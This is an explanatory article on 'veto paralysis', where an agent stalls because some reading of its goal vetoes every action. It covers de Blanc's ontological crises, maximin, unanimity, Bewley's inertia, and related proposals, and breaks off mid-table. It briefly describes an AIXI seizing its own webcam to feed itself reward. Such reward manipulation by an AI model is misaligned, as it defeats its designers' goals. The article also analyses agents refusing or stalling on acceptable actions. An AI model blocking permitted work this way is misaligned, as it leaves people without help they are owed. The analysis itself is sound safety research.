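# Veto paralysis: when one reading of a goal can block every action

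## How can one goal come to have several readings?

Veto paralysis occurs when an artificial agent stops acting because every available action looks bad under at least one interpretation of its goal. The designer may have written a sensible goal, but when the agent replaces its picture of the world with a better one, it has to carry the old goal across. If there are several acceptable ways to do that, and the agent gives each of them a veto, there may be no action that all of them allow. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep such systems from doing harm, came to the problem through agents that revise their picture of the world in this way. The rules that produce the veto come from decision theory and economics.

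### Goals and world models

A utility function gives each state of the world a number, with higher numbers for states that are better by the agent's goal. A world model describes the states the world can be in and how actions change them; older texts call it an ontology. Designers can write the two separately. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a paper on robots whose designers leave something out of the goal, defines a world model as a standard decision problem without the rewards. It consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, then adds a utility function to the world model, and the agent picks the way of behaving with the highest expected utility.

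The utility function and the world model are separate, but the utility function accepts only states of the model its designer had in mind. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep some region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature is a fact about the movement of atoms, so the utility function takes that movement as its input. If the agent is given a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not refer to them. The agent can then predict the results of its actions better but has no way to rank them. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they model, uses the term for cases where the things we value are missing from better models.

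One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal on the agent's sensor inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, maximises the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a builder cares about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. The article *ontology identification*, which discusses an agent meant to fill the universe with diamond, gives the example of an AIXI that wants pictures of diamonds and can get them by seizing control of its own webcam and showing itself pictures.

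A goal defined on an old world model needs a translation before it can apply to a new one. The translation maps states of the new model to states of the old one, so the old utility function can score a new state by scoring the old state it maps to. Each translation gives a utility function on the new model, and that function is one reading of the goal.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc tried to compute the translation. He works with finite state models, which have a fixed number of hidden states that the agent never sees directly. At each time step, the agent sends a motor symbol (an action), the model moves to a new hidden state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the new state emits a sensor symbol. The model consists of a matrix of transition probabilities for each action and one matrix of sensor probabilities. The motor and sensor symbols belong to the agent's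 body and are the same in both models.

De Blanc's translation, φ, maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. He wants it to meet three conditions. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they are the same up to a renaming of states, φ should be that renaming. And if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism. The third condition matters most, and de Blanc justifies it on the grounds that both models describe the same reality and so ought to resemble each other.

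To turn "nearly" into a number, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new, which need not be a true inverse. He then checks how well each model can replace the other. He translates a state of the new model into the old one with φ, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back with φ⁻¹. The result should match the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and for every action. After translation, the two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

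He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which tells how much extra surprise someone suffers, on average, by trusting forecast Q when events follow forecast P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log( P(i) / Q(i) )

It is zero when the forecasts agree, and infinite when Q rules out something that P allows. De Blanc treats a model's own predictions as P and the predictions that pass through the maps as Q, adds up the divergences over all states, actions and sensors, and looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that make the sum smallest. (His printed formula has one map too many in each sensor term, so the matrix sizes clash. His prose gives the form that works.)

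His test case is a corridor. The agent believes that it stands in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, it stays put if it pushes against an end, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best translation de Blanc found was this, with each column showing where one new cell goes:

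| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map sends the ends to the ends and their neighbours to their neighbours, and it splits the middle cell almost evenly. Under this map, the right end is worth 1 and all other cells are worth 0, as most people would expect.

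The fit is poorer in the middle than that result suggests. If the agent is in new cell 3 and moves right, the new model puts it in cell 4 with certainty. Multiplying out de Blanc's matrices shows that the detour through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36, cell 5 about 0.50 and cell 3 0.14, so this case adds log(1/0.36), or about 1.02, to the sum. De Blanc's remark that translating there and back nearly recovers the original state holds for the end cells, but the middle cell comes back as itself with probability 0.276 and as one of its neighbours with probability of about 0.72.

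### Where the readings come from

The new corridor has three cells between its ends, while the old one had two. The sensors cannot tell these cells apart, so the middle one has no clear counterpart. De Blanc's φ is in effect a mixture of two definite translations, one that sends the middle cell to old cell 2 and one that sends it to old cell 3. The choice makes no difference for his goal because both old cells are worth 0, but it matters if their values differ. In an example that is not de Blanc's, if old cell 2 is worth −1, old cell 3 is worth 2 and the ends are worth 0, then the middle cell is worth −1 on one reading and 2 on the other. Each additional ambiguous cell doubles the number of translations, so ten such cells would give 1,024.

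De Blanc briefly mentions a different ambiguity, that perhaps the agent should stand one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than it thought. In the old model "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same cell, and in the new one they are not. His criterion does resolve this ambiguity. If a map sent new cell 4 to the old right end, the old model would predict the "right end" signal with certainty where the new model predicts "neither", and the penalty for that is infinite.

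Symmetry produces ties that no criterion of this kind can break. An automorphism, in the definition used by *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models* (2022), maps a decision problem onto itself and preserves its structure. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) gives the example of a robot throwing a ball, where swapping left and right in both the situation and the action turns the best throw with one hand into the best throw with the other. De Blanc keeps the action symbols fixed, so a left-right swap would not count for him, but a rotation would. If the old corridor is bent into a ring of four identical cells, shifting every cell one place round leaves all the actions and sensor signals working exactly as before. Any translation into the ring therefore gets the same score whether or not such a shift follows it. If the goal was to stand in one particular cell, it now has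 four readings with the same score. De Blanc's requirements rule out using the names of the cells to choose between them. The agent's belief about where it is standing now might break the tie, but his sum has no term for that.

The search also adds candidate maps. De Blanc used hill-climbing, which starts from a random map and makes small improvements until none is left. It ended at several different local optima, and the map above is the best of ten runs. He does not print the others. A worse local optimum is weak evidence of a real ambiguity, since the search may have got stuck. But de Blanc concedes that his method is not computationally tractable for large models, and there an agent would have trouble telling a real ambiguity from a stuck search. Another measure could well favour another map. In an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de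 Blanc*, one reader asked why he chose the Kullback–Leibler divergence, given that it changes when P and Q are swapped.

Some readings differ over what the goal's author cares about, and better search and better measures would not settle those cases. *Ontology identification* describes programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei, and who define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Their agent then discovers nuclear physics. The common-sense reading is that "carbon" now means a nucleus with six protons. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons and is heavier. The programmers never had occasion to ask whether it counts, and the article compares this question to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Even if people knew all the facts about chimpanzee brains, they would still have to decide how much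 to care about chimpanzees.

Not every change of model has this effect. Two models can make identical predictions and have quite different internal structures, a point the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) examines when a hidden variable in one model is guaranteed to be a function of the hidden variable in the other. It assumes that both models agree about the observations, and that in each model the hidden variable explains all the dependence between separate parts of those observations. The guarantee then holds exactly when each part alone determines the first model's variable, and it holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which can be determined from any chunk of the gas. So de Blanc's opening example may be one of the easier cases.

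But it is a strong assumption here that the models agree, because agents tend to change models when the old predictions fail. The two corridors already differ, since crossing from end to end takes three moves in one and four in the other. The more the models differ, the less such a guarantee covers, and the more often features that used to occur together stop doing so. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, named this separation of features model splintering.

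### Averaging the readings, or keeping them apart

De Blanc's matrix averages over the split. With the illustrative values above, the middle cell is worth 0.503 × (−1) + 0.496 × 2, or about 0.49. The agent then has a single utility function, in which the disagreement no longer appears. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that planning on the average over a set of possible reward functions is the same as planning with a single reward function, their mean.

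The agent can instead keep −1 and 2 as a set of separate readings, but it then needs a rule for acting on the set. Suppose it stands at the left end, which is worth 0 on both readings. Ignoring the other cells, it can either do nothing (the null action) or go and stand in the middle cell.

Under the expected-value rule, the agent gives each reading a probability and takes the action with the highest average score. Here it goes to the middle cell, because that action's average score of 0.49 is more than 0.

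The maximin rule scores each action by its worst reading and picks the action with the highest score. The middle cell scores −1 and staying scores 0, so the agent stays.

Under the unanimity rule, the agent takes the null action unless there is another action that every reading prefers to it. One reading ranks the middle cell below the left end, and that veto keeps the agent where it is.

Expected value, maximin and unanimity all have a history outside AI. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), which is about choosing policies when the evidence fits several theories, presents expected value and maximin as standard criteria. The model in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) applies unanimity to a set of utility functions: a person ranks one prospect at least as high as another only if every function in the set does, and otherwise reserves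 judgment. This leaves many pairs unranked, but the agent still has to act. The economist Truman Bewley's inertia condition, described in *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020), gives the agent a default option that it leaves only for something it definitely prefers. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) contrasts unanimity with maximin using a set of probability distributions instead of utility functions. If each distribution is one expert's opinion, unanimity requires every expert to rank one option above the other, while maximin compares the options' lowest expected utilities.

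Maximin compares numbers across readings, so it needs a zero point, an outcome that every reading scores as 0. If that outcome is the null action, another action wins only when its worst score is above 0, meaning every reading scores it above the null action. The two rules then agree on whether to act at all.

One reason for a cautious designer to prefer maximin or unanimity to the average is that the probabilities may have no basis. The 0.503 in de Blanc's map is the value that best helps one model imitate the other, and its calculation does not include what the programmer would have wanted in the middle cell. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* presents maximin as a rule for decision makers who do not find it credible to put probabilities on the possibilities.

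The other reason is that some mistakes are much worse than a missed opportunity. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to meet only grass and dirt, but the robot comes to lava. A reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour everywhere Alice tested, so the robot has no good reason to trust the one she happened to write. Averaging over the candidates may favour the short route through the lava, but judging each route by its worst case will not, as long as one candidate penalises lava heavily enough. The same rule would also steer the robot away from unfamiliar things that are good, such as the giant pot of gold in the paper's example.

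## What does it mean for every action to be blocked?

In the corridor, the veto left the agent only one option, staying where it was. Vetoes can also rule out staying put, leaving the agent no options, and a milder rule can leave several options open with no way to choose between them. People loosely call all three conditions "paralysis", but they need different fixes, so it helps to work through them using the same numbers.

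The scores below are invented. Each reading of the goal has its own scale for scoring four actions. A score under 0 means that the outcome falls short of what the goal requires on that reading.

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | −3 | 2 | −3 |
| Action A | 4 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Action B | −2 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Action C | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

### Three conditions that go by one name

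Suppose each reading permits only the actions it scores at 0 or more, and the agent may take only actions that every reading permits. Reading 1 permits doing nothing, A and C. Reading 2 permits A, B and C. Reading 3 permits doing nothing and B. Any two readings share a permitted option, but all three share none, so the intersection of the permitted sets P₁, P₂ and P₃ is empty. This is the strict form of paralysis.

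The strict form can occur only if at least one reading forbids doing nothing. Here that is reading 2, under which something is already going wrong and the agent ought to stop it. If a goal consists only of prohibitions that an idle agent can never break, every reading permits doing nothing, so the strict form cannot occur. When it does occur, the rule selects no action, but the machine will still do something. It may crash, repeat its last command or fall back on a default that nobody thought about.

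The weak form comes from the unanimity rule, which ignores the line at 0 and compares each action with doing nothing. Subtracting the top row of the table from the others gives the gains:

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | +3 | +5 | −3 |
| Action B | −3 | +6 | +1 |
| Action C | +2 | +4 | −4 |

Each of the three actions other than doing nothing has one negative gain, so each is vetoed and the agent does nothing. The null action is never vetoed under this rule, because its gain over itself is 0. The unanimity rule can therefore produce the weak form but never the strict one. Doing nothing can still be a bad outcome. Under Reading 2, it has the lowest score in the whole table, so any of the other three actions would be better.

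A third rule forbids an action only if some other single action is better under every reading. In the table, A beats C on all three readings, so the rule forbids C. No action beats A, B or doing nothing on all three readings, so the agent may take any of them. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, calls this rule maximality and compares it with several others. In his setting, the agent is unsure of the probabilities and has a set of probability distributions instead of a set of readings. The same mathematics applies because each distribution gives each action an expected gain, and these gains fill a table like the one above.

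When the set of actions is finite, this rule always permits at least one. Suppose we start with any action and keep switching to another that beats the current one under every reading, for as long as such an action exists. Each switch raises the score under every reading, so we never return to an earlier action and must eventually stop. The rule permits the action where we stop, because no other action beats it under every reading.

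The argument can fail when the menu is infinite. If action number n scores 1 − 1/n under every reading, the next action is always better, so the rule forbids them all even though the readings agree completely. Troffaes proves that a permitted action exists whenever the menu is compact, which roughly means that it is bounded and contains the limits its options approach.

Disagreement among readings has opposite effects on these rules. Troffaes points out that maximality permits fewer decisions as beliefs become more definite, so adding distributions can never shrink the permitted set. Under the unanimity rule, a new reading can add vetoes but never remove one. If the readings differ so much that no action beats any other under all of them, maximality permits every action on the menu, while unanimity permits only the null action. An agent using maximality is then not blocked, but it needs some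 other way to choose, even if only a coin toss.

### Maximin always gives an answer

On a finite menu, the maximin rule always picks at least one action, though there may be ties. Each action has a worst score, and any finite list of numbers has a largest. In the first table, the worst scores are −3, −1, −2 and −2, so the rule picks A. Maximin also never picks an action that another one beats under every reading. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, lists this as a property that maximin shares with maximality.

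Troffaes works through an example that shows how different the answers can be. A coin has a chance of heads somewhere between 28% and 70%, and the agent has to take one of six bets:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 |

Maximality forbids bets 4 and 6 because, at every chance of heads in the range, bet 5 has a higher expected gain than bet 4 and bet 1 has a higher expected gain than bet 6. It permits the other four bets. Maximin permits only the sure payment of 2.35. The next best bet under maximin is bet 3, whose expected gain falls to 2.28 when the chance of heads is 28%.

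The sure payment is never the best choice. Bet 2 is best when the chance of heads is below 40%, bet 3 between 40% and two thirds, and bet 1 above that. If an action were permitted only when it was best under every distribution, every action would be blocked, which is the strict form again. Maximin avoids this by selecting a compromise that isn't best under any distribution.

The sure payment also shows how maximin can lead to inaction. It is worth 2.35 under every distribution, so maximin selects a bet instead only if the bet's expected gain is above 2.35 under all of them. The same is true of any option with a constant score. If that option is the null action, the agent does nothing unless another action scores higher under every distribution.

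### When maximin and unanimity stall together

In the first table, the null action's score varies across readings. Maximin picks A, while unanimity picks the null action. If we shift each reading's scale so that the null action scores 0 on all of them, the scores become the gains in the second table. The worst scores of A, B and C are then −3, −3 and −4, so maximin also picks the null action.

This holds in general. Write gᵢ(a) for the gain of action a under reading i, and score each action by its smallest gain:

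m(a) = minᵢ gᵢ(a)

Since m(null) = 0, maximin leaves the null action only for an action whose gains are all positive.

Conversely, suppose some action has a positive gain under every reading. If there are finitely many readings, the smallest of those gains is positive, so this action scores higher than the null action and maximin does not choose the null action. With this zero point, maximin therefore chooses an action other than the null action exactly when the unanimity rule approves one.

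The proof settles ties in favour of the null action. An action with gains of 0, 0 and 5 has a worst score of 0, so the agent takes the null action instead. A looser unanimity rule, which required only that an action be better under at least one reading and worse under none, would let the agent act. With infinitely many readings, unanimity and maximin can also disagree when every gain is positive. If the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, they have no lower limit above 0, so the action passes the unanimity test but only ties with the null action under maximin.

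The equivalence covers only whether the agent moves, not which action it takes. If several actions pass, maximin picks the one with the best worst gain, while the unanimity rule does not choose between them. Maximin's pick depends on the scale of each reading as well as its zero point. Multiplying one reading's gains by ten can change which approved action wins, but not whether any action wins, because every gain keeps its sign.

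Setting each reading's zero point at the null action makes maximin stall at least as often as any other choice of zero point. Suppose some action a scores above doing nothing on every reading, and add any constant to each reading. On the reading where a now scores worst, doing nothing scores lower still. The worst score for doing nothing is therefore below a's worst score, so maximin will not choose to do nothing. Other zero points can let the agent take an action that some reading scores below doing nothing, as it does when it picks A on the original scores.

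### Where to put the zero

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem in the appendix to their paper on reward design. In their set-up, each path a robot can take has a list of features, which are numbers such as how much grass or dirt the path crosses. A reward function gives each feature a weight, and the reward for a path is the weighted sum of its features. The robot has a sample of sets of weights that the designer might have meant, which are its readings of the goal, and it plans for the worst of them.

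They consider a choice between two actions with features φ₁ and φ₂. Subtracting φ₂ from both gives the second action features of 0, so it scores 0 whatever the weights are. The first then scores w · (φ₁ − φ₂), and its worst score is above 0 only if its score is above 0 for every weight vector in the sample. So the robot takes the second action unless the first scores higher on every reading.

Moving the zero of the features can change which action the robot takes, even though nothing in the world has changed. Suppose the first action has features (3, 1) and the second has (2, 2), and one weight vector counts only the first feature while the other counts only the second. If the zero is at the second action, the first scores 1 and −1, and the robot takes the second. If the zero is at the first action, the second scores −1 and 1, and the robot takes the first. In both cases, the robot takes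 the action at zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this clearly undesirable, since the zero of a feature is usually arbitrary.

An agent that averages over the readings does not have this problem. A shift adds the same amount to every action's average score, so the ranking stays the same. In the first table, with equal weights on the readings, A has the highest average wherever the zero is set.

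The lesson they draw is that rewards are relative and need a reference point. They try three, and each gives inaction a different meaning.

One is the initial state, whose features become 0, so every reading agrees about the value of being there. When the readings differ widely about everything else, the robot tries to stay in place. Because the zero belongs to a state rather than to an action, doing nothing keeps the robot at 0 only if the world holds still, and in that case the equivalence above applies. If the robot is in a boat on a river and does nothing, the current carries it away from the initial state, so the null action has gains and losses of its own. Maximin may then have the robot row hard to stay where it was.

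Another reference point is the average feature count from training, meaning the features the robot would collect on average by following the designer's stated reward in the environment the designer had in mind. When in doubt, a robot with this reference point falls back on what it did in training, such as fetching things along dirt paths. This reference point did best in a preliminary comparison, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the similarity between their training and test environments. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

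The last one is the logarithm of a normalising constant. For each weight vector wᵢ it is

cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)) dξ

where ξ runs over all the paths the robot could take. Subtracting cᵢ from the reward of a path gives the logarithm of the probability that a roughly optimal planner with those weights would take that path. The robot then looks for a path that would be a fairly likely choice under every reading. Loosely, this corrects for how much reward is on offer under each reading. No particular outcome sits at 0, and standing still has no privilege. It wins only if it compares well with the alternatives.

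The example table below gives each action's worst score under different zero points, to show how much the choice of zero point matters. Action B stands in for a routine from training, and the normalising constant is calculated as if the four actions were the only possible paths.

| Zero point | Do nothing | A | B | C | Maximin takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as first written | −3 | −1 | −2 | −2 | A |
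| Doing nothing | 0 | −3 | −3 | −4 | Do nothing |
| Routine from training (B) | −6 | −4 | 0 | −5 | B |
| Log normalising constant | −6.41 | −4.33 | −6.35 | −5.33 | A |

The readings are the same in every row, but the agent ends up with three different outcomes. With the zero at the training routine, it is as stuck as it was with the zero at doing nothing, but now it keeps doing B, even though reading 1 gives that action its lowest score. A stalled agent can therefore look busy, so "null action" has to cover carrying on as before as well as doing nothing.

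Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also had to choose how the robot computes the worst case. It can take the minimum over whole paths, or it can take the minimum at each time step and add these up. The second method is more conservative because a different reading can give the lowest score at each step. Suppose a plan has two steps, with gains of +3 and −2 under one reading and −2 and +3 under another. The whole plan totals +1 under both readings, so the first method accepts it. The second method takes −2 at each step, and the total of −4 blocks the plan. An agent that uses the second method can therefore stall even when a plan is good under every reading, and it blocks more plans than an agent that requires unanimity only on whole plans. In the experiments, however, the step-by-step method was more robust to errors in estimating the readings.

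### Bewley's inertia

Truman Bewley introduced his inertia condition in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a 1986 Yale discussion paper that a journal later reprinted (Bewley, 2002). The paper starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. Standard theory assumes that a person can rank any two gambles. Bewley drops that assumption, keeps the others, and proves that the person then behaves as if holding a set of probability distributions. Such a person prefers one gamble to another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set.

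Many pairs of gambles have no ranking under this definition, so Bewley adds two assumptions to predict behaviour. The first, which he calls maximality, is that people never follow a plan if another is better under every distribution. This is the rule from Troffaes that forbids C in the example. The second, inertia, is that there is a status quo and people accept an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. Maximality alone permits too many plans, but adding inertia can rule out every alternative to the status quo.

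Bewley claims only that the second assumption, inertia, is consistent with rationality. He writes that "inertia is not a consequence of rationality" and that it would be equally rational to pick an option that has no ranking against the status quo. So when an agent stalls because the readings disagree about every option, the disagreement alone does not require it to stay put. The designer has added that requirement and would need a separate reason for it, such as a belief that the status quo is safe.

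There is one argument for switching only to options that are better under every distribution. If someone picks haphazardly between unranked options, another person may be able to lead them from A to C to B and back to A, collecting a small payment along the way. Someone who follows the rule can't be exploited this way, because they never return to an option they have left.

In Bewley's theory, a person who rejects a new alternative carries on with their previous plans, which is closer to the training zero point than to standing still. His three versions of the idea differ in what counts as new. In the strictest, the person had assigned the alternative a probability of zero, and the status quo is whatever they were planning to do before it appeared. In another, the person expects that new alternatives may come up and uses them only where every plan that ignored them would be worse. Bewley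 notes that there may be no plan that satisfies both this version and maximality, but he proves that one exists if the new alternatives are independent of everything else in the person's life. The loosest version recognizes that nobody can plan for everything, so people don't use unforeseen alternatives unless doing so is an improvement from where they stand when they learn of them.

The surprise version fits an agent that has just changed its world model, since the new model can contain actions and outcomes that its old plans left out. But one of Bewley's examples shows that such an agent can be blocked solely because of what it did earlier. Someone with an uncertain future income borrows money today without considering that insurance against a low income might be offered later. The chance of a low income is between one sixth and one third. When the insurance is offered, buying a small amount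 is a gain if the chance is one third and a loss if it is one sixth, so the person turns it down. If the person had thought of insurance at the start, they could have done better at every probability in the range by borrowing slightly more and buying insurance if it was offered.

If the status quo moves with each accepted offer, the outcome also depends on the order of the offers. *Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and Lorell, gives the example of two people who share a pizza and change the topping only if both prefer the new one. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom, and John ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy. Both rank sausage first and plain cheese last. Starting from cheese, they accept whatever is offered first. If that is anchovy, David then vetoes pepperoni and mushroom. If it is pepperoni, John vetoes anchovy. Unless they are offered sausage, they end up stuck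 on one of those two toppings. So whether a set of readings is paralysing depends on the state the agent is in when it applies them.

Bewley contrasts his theory with the maximin theory of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in which a person judges each gamble by its lowest expected value over a set of distributions. The maximin theory ranks all gambles and has no status quo. Bewley expects people who follow it to be very willing to buy insurance, while people with inertia might not trade at all. The result about zero points explains the difference, since their maximin rule scores final outcomes. If it scored gains over the status quo instead, it would refuse the same trades as Bewley's rule.

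### A veto for every part of a plan

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, proposed a more fine-grained veto in 2020. In his example, an agent builds plans out of smaller pieces. A plan to put on a sock includes some hand movements, an idea of how socks stretch and the thought of looking in the drawer. The agent has never encountered this exact combination, so it cannot have learned how rewarding the whole plan is. It can only predict the reward for each piece, and it needs a rule to combine those predictions.

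Byrnes describes a range of such rules. At one end, a plan's value is the minimum of the predictions for its pieces, in the middle it is their mean, and at the other end it is their maximum. A plan with pieces at 5, 4 and −1 is worth −1 under the minimum, about 2.7 under the mean and 5 under the maximum. He suggests that designers build a cautious agent near the minimum, so that any piece the agent finds bad makes the whole plan unappealing. The aim is an assistant that does only what looks good in every respect, and otherwise stops to ask.

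Like a step-by-step minimum, this rule lets any part of a plan veto the whole, so it is stricter than unanimity among readings. A visit to the dentist might be good overall under every reading of "look after your health", but a minimum over its parts rejects it because one part is painful. An agent built this way could stall with only one reading of its goal.

It could also reach the strict form. Byrnes uses the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from several people onto one, as an example of a plan with a very good piece (saving lives) and a very bad one (causing a death). The minimum rule rejects this plan. But letting the trolley run on is also a plan, and it includes the deaths on the main track. If the agent predicts a bad reward for that piece too, the rule leaves it no acceptable plan. Byrnes says a designer would have to make doing nothing automatically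 acceptable when every possibility is unpalatable. This would exempt the null action from the veto and turn the strict form into the weak one. He does not say how to do this in a system that learns its predictions.

He also mentions that the rule needs a threshold, and that a badly placed one either stops the AI from doing anything or lets important conflicts through. He calls the proposal vague and one part of a very incomplete story.

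### The Right-to-Act protocol

A recent version of the all-conditions rule does include the exemption. In *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, Lavi (2026) proposes a check between an AI system's decision and its execution. A designer lists the conditions C₁ to Cₙ that a kind of action must meet, such as sufficient evidence or proper authority. Each condition returns 1 or 0 for a proposed action. If all return 1, the protocol allows the action. Otherwise the result is "non-action", which can mean deferring the decision, passing it to someone else or asking for more information.

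Lavi's main formal claim is that a weighted score cannot do the same job as the protocol. A scoring system adds up favourable signals and allows an action when the total reaches a threshold. If an action fails one required condition but its other signals are enough to reach the threshold, the score allows it and the protocol refuses it.

The "if" matters in this proof. If a designer sets the threshold equal to the sum of all the weights, only an action with full marks on every signal passes, which is the protocol's own rule. Lavi handles this case by classifying such a system as a hard-constraint system, not a true score. With that proviso the result is correct, but it shows little more than that a rule allowing trade-offs differs from one that doesn't.

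In Lavi's example, an online platform's AI proposes to disable a user's account. The model's confidence is high, the account has a suspicious history, and the total score passes the threshold. But nobody has checked the context, and the signals might come from a hacked device or a group of users making coordinated reports. Under the protocol, the missing check alone stops the AI from disabling the account, and the case goes to a person or back for more information. The example is hypothetical, and Lavi reports no trial of the protocol. He leaves open how to choose the conditions and does not claim that every decision can be reduced to yes-or-no tests.

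The conditions in this protocol resemble the lists of permitted options at the start of this section, since an action has to satisfy all of them. They cannot produce the strict form, because non-action is the default when an action fails the test, and is never tested itself. For example, if the account really does belong to a fraudster, leaving it open for another week might well fail a condition about protecting other users, but the protocol does not check this.

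## Which sets of readings block everything, and which leave room to act?

Each action has a list of gains, one for each reading. The agent stalls when no available action has only positive gains. This is true under the unanimity rule and under maximin with its zero point at the null action, so the conditions below apply to both.

Some of these conditions come from standard theorems in utility theory, game theory and geometry, with readings in place of voters or players. The results on opposed readings, independent ambiguities and symmetry follow from arithmetic alone.

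### Opposed readings

Two readings can block every action on any menu. Suppose the gains under reading 2 are always the negatives of the gains under reading 1. If an action gains 5 under reading 1, it loses 5 under reading 2, which vetoes it. If it loses under reading 1, reading 1 vetoes it. If it gains 0 under both, it is no improvement on the null action. So nothing passes. The same argument works if reading 2's gains are any other negative multiple of reading 1's, such as −3 times. Adding more readings can't help, because a new reading never removes a veto.

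Swapping labels can produce such a pair. Suppose an old model has a valve that is either open, worth 1, or closed, worth −1. The new model has two valve positions, but nothing in it determines which one corresponds to the old "open". One reading scores the positions 1 and −1, and the other scores them −1 and 1, so turning the valve gains 2 under one reading and loses 2 under the other.

Two readings can also block every action without being exact opposites, as long as each action fails under at least one of them. In the previous section's table of gains, readings 1 and 3 are enough to veto all three actions.

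Two readings can be enough to block every change, however many states there are to choose from. In an earlier essay, *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth represents an agent that leaves some states unranked against each other as a committee that changes the current state only by unanimous agreement. If there are finitely many states and the agent's preferences contain no cycles, a finite committee can reproduce those preferences, and the smallest such committee has as many members as their "order dimension". If no state ranks above any other, two members are enough. One ranks the states in some order and the other ranks them in reverse, so one of them opposes any change.

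### Only the outermost readings count

Adding a reading doesn't always add a veto. Suppose reading 3 is a weighted average of readings 1 and 2:

g₃(a) = w · g₁(a) + (1 − w) · g₂(a), with w between 0 and 1

If g₁(a) and g₂(a) are both positive, g₃(a) is positive too, so every action that passes the first two readings also passes the third. For example, if the third reading puts 30% of the weight on the first and 70% on the second, an action with gains of +4 and +1 under those two has a gain of +1.9 under the third.

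In the corridor, de Blanc's best map mixes two definite translations, so its reading is an average of theirs. A cautious agent that already holds those two can add his map, or any other mixture of them, without gaining any vetoes.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, study the general case of rankings that require unanimous agreement within a set of utility functions. Many different sets can produce the same ranking. Two sets do so exactly when they generate the same collection of functions by adding their functions together with non-negative weights, adding constants and taking limits. This is an abstract version of an earlier uniqueness result for lotteries over prizes, which Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*.

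Conversely, a reading outside the collection changes the ranking of at least one pair of lotteries, but the agent may never face that pair. In the previous section's table, reading 2 gave action B a gain of +6, more than either of the other readings did. Reading 2 therefore can't be an average of the other two, yet it vetoed nothing on that menu.

McCarthy and colleagues also show that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences only if the preferences satisfy independence and a continuity condition. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves their ranking unchanged. These two requirements are enough when the space of options has finitely or countably many dimensions, but not always when it has more. So the conditions in this section apply to many agents that leave options unranked, even if nobody built them with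 a list of translations.

The number of readings can therefore be a poor guide to how restrictive they are. Ten ambiguous cells, each with a lower and a higher possible value, can produce 1,024 readings, none of which is an average of the others. But if the null action leaves the agent in a cell whose value is certain, every action has its smallest gain under the reading that gives all ambiguous cells their lower values. This holds whatever the action's probabilities of landing the agent in each cell, so an action that passes this reading passes all the others.

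If the agent's present cell is also ambiguous, the deciding reading gives that cell its higher value and all the others their lower values. In both cases the agent stalls only when this pessimistic reading would stall it on its own. But a fit criterion such as de Blanc's may rule out some of the combinations, because neighbouring cells have to map to cells that behave like neighbours. If it rules out the pessimistic reading, the agent has more room to act, particularly if it can choose between actions at random.

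### Choosing by lottery

Suppose the agent may toss a coin to choose its action. Each reading then scores the toss by its expected gain. Here are two menus with two actions each:

| Menu | Option | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
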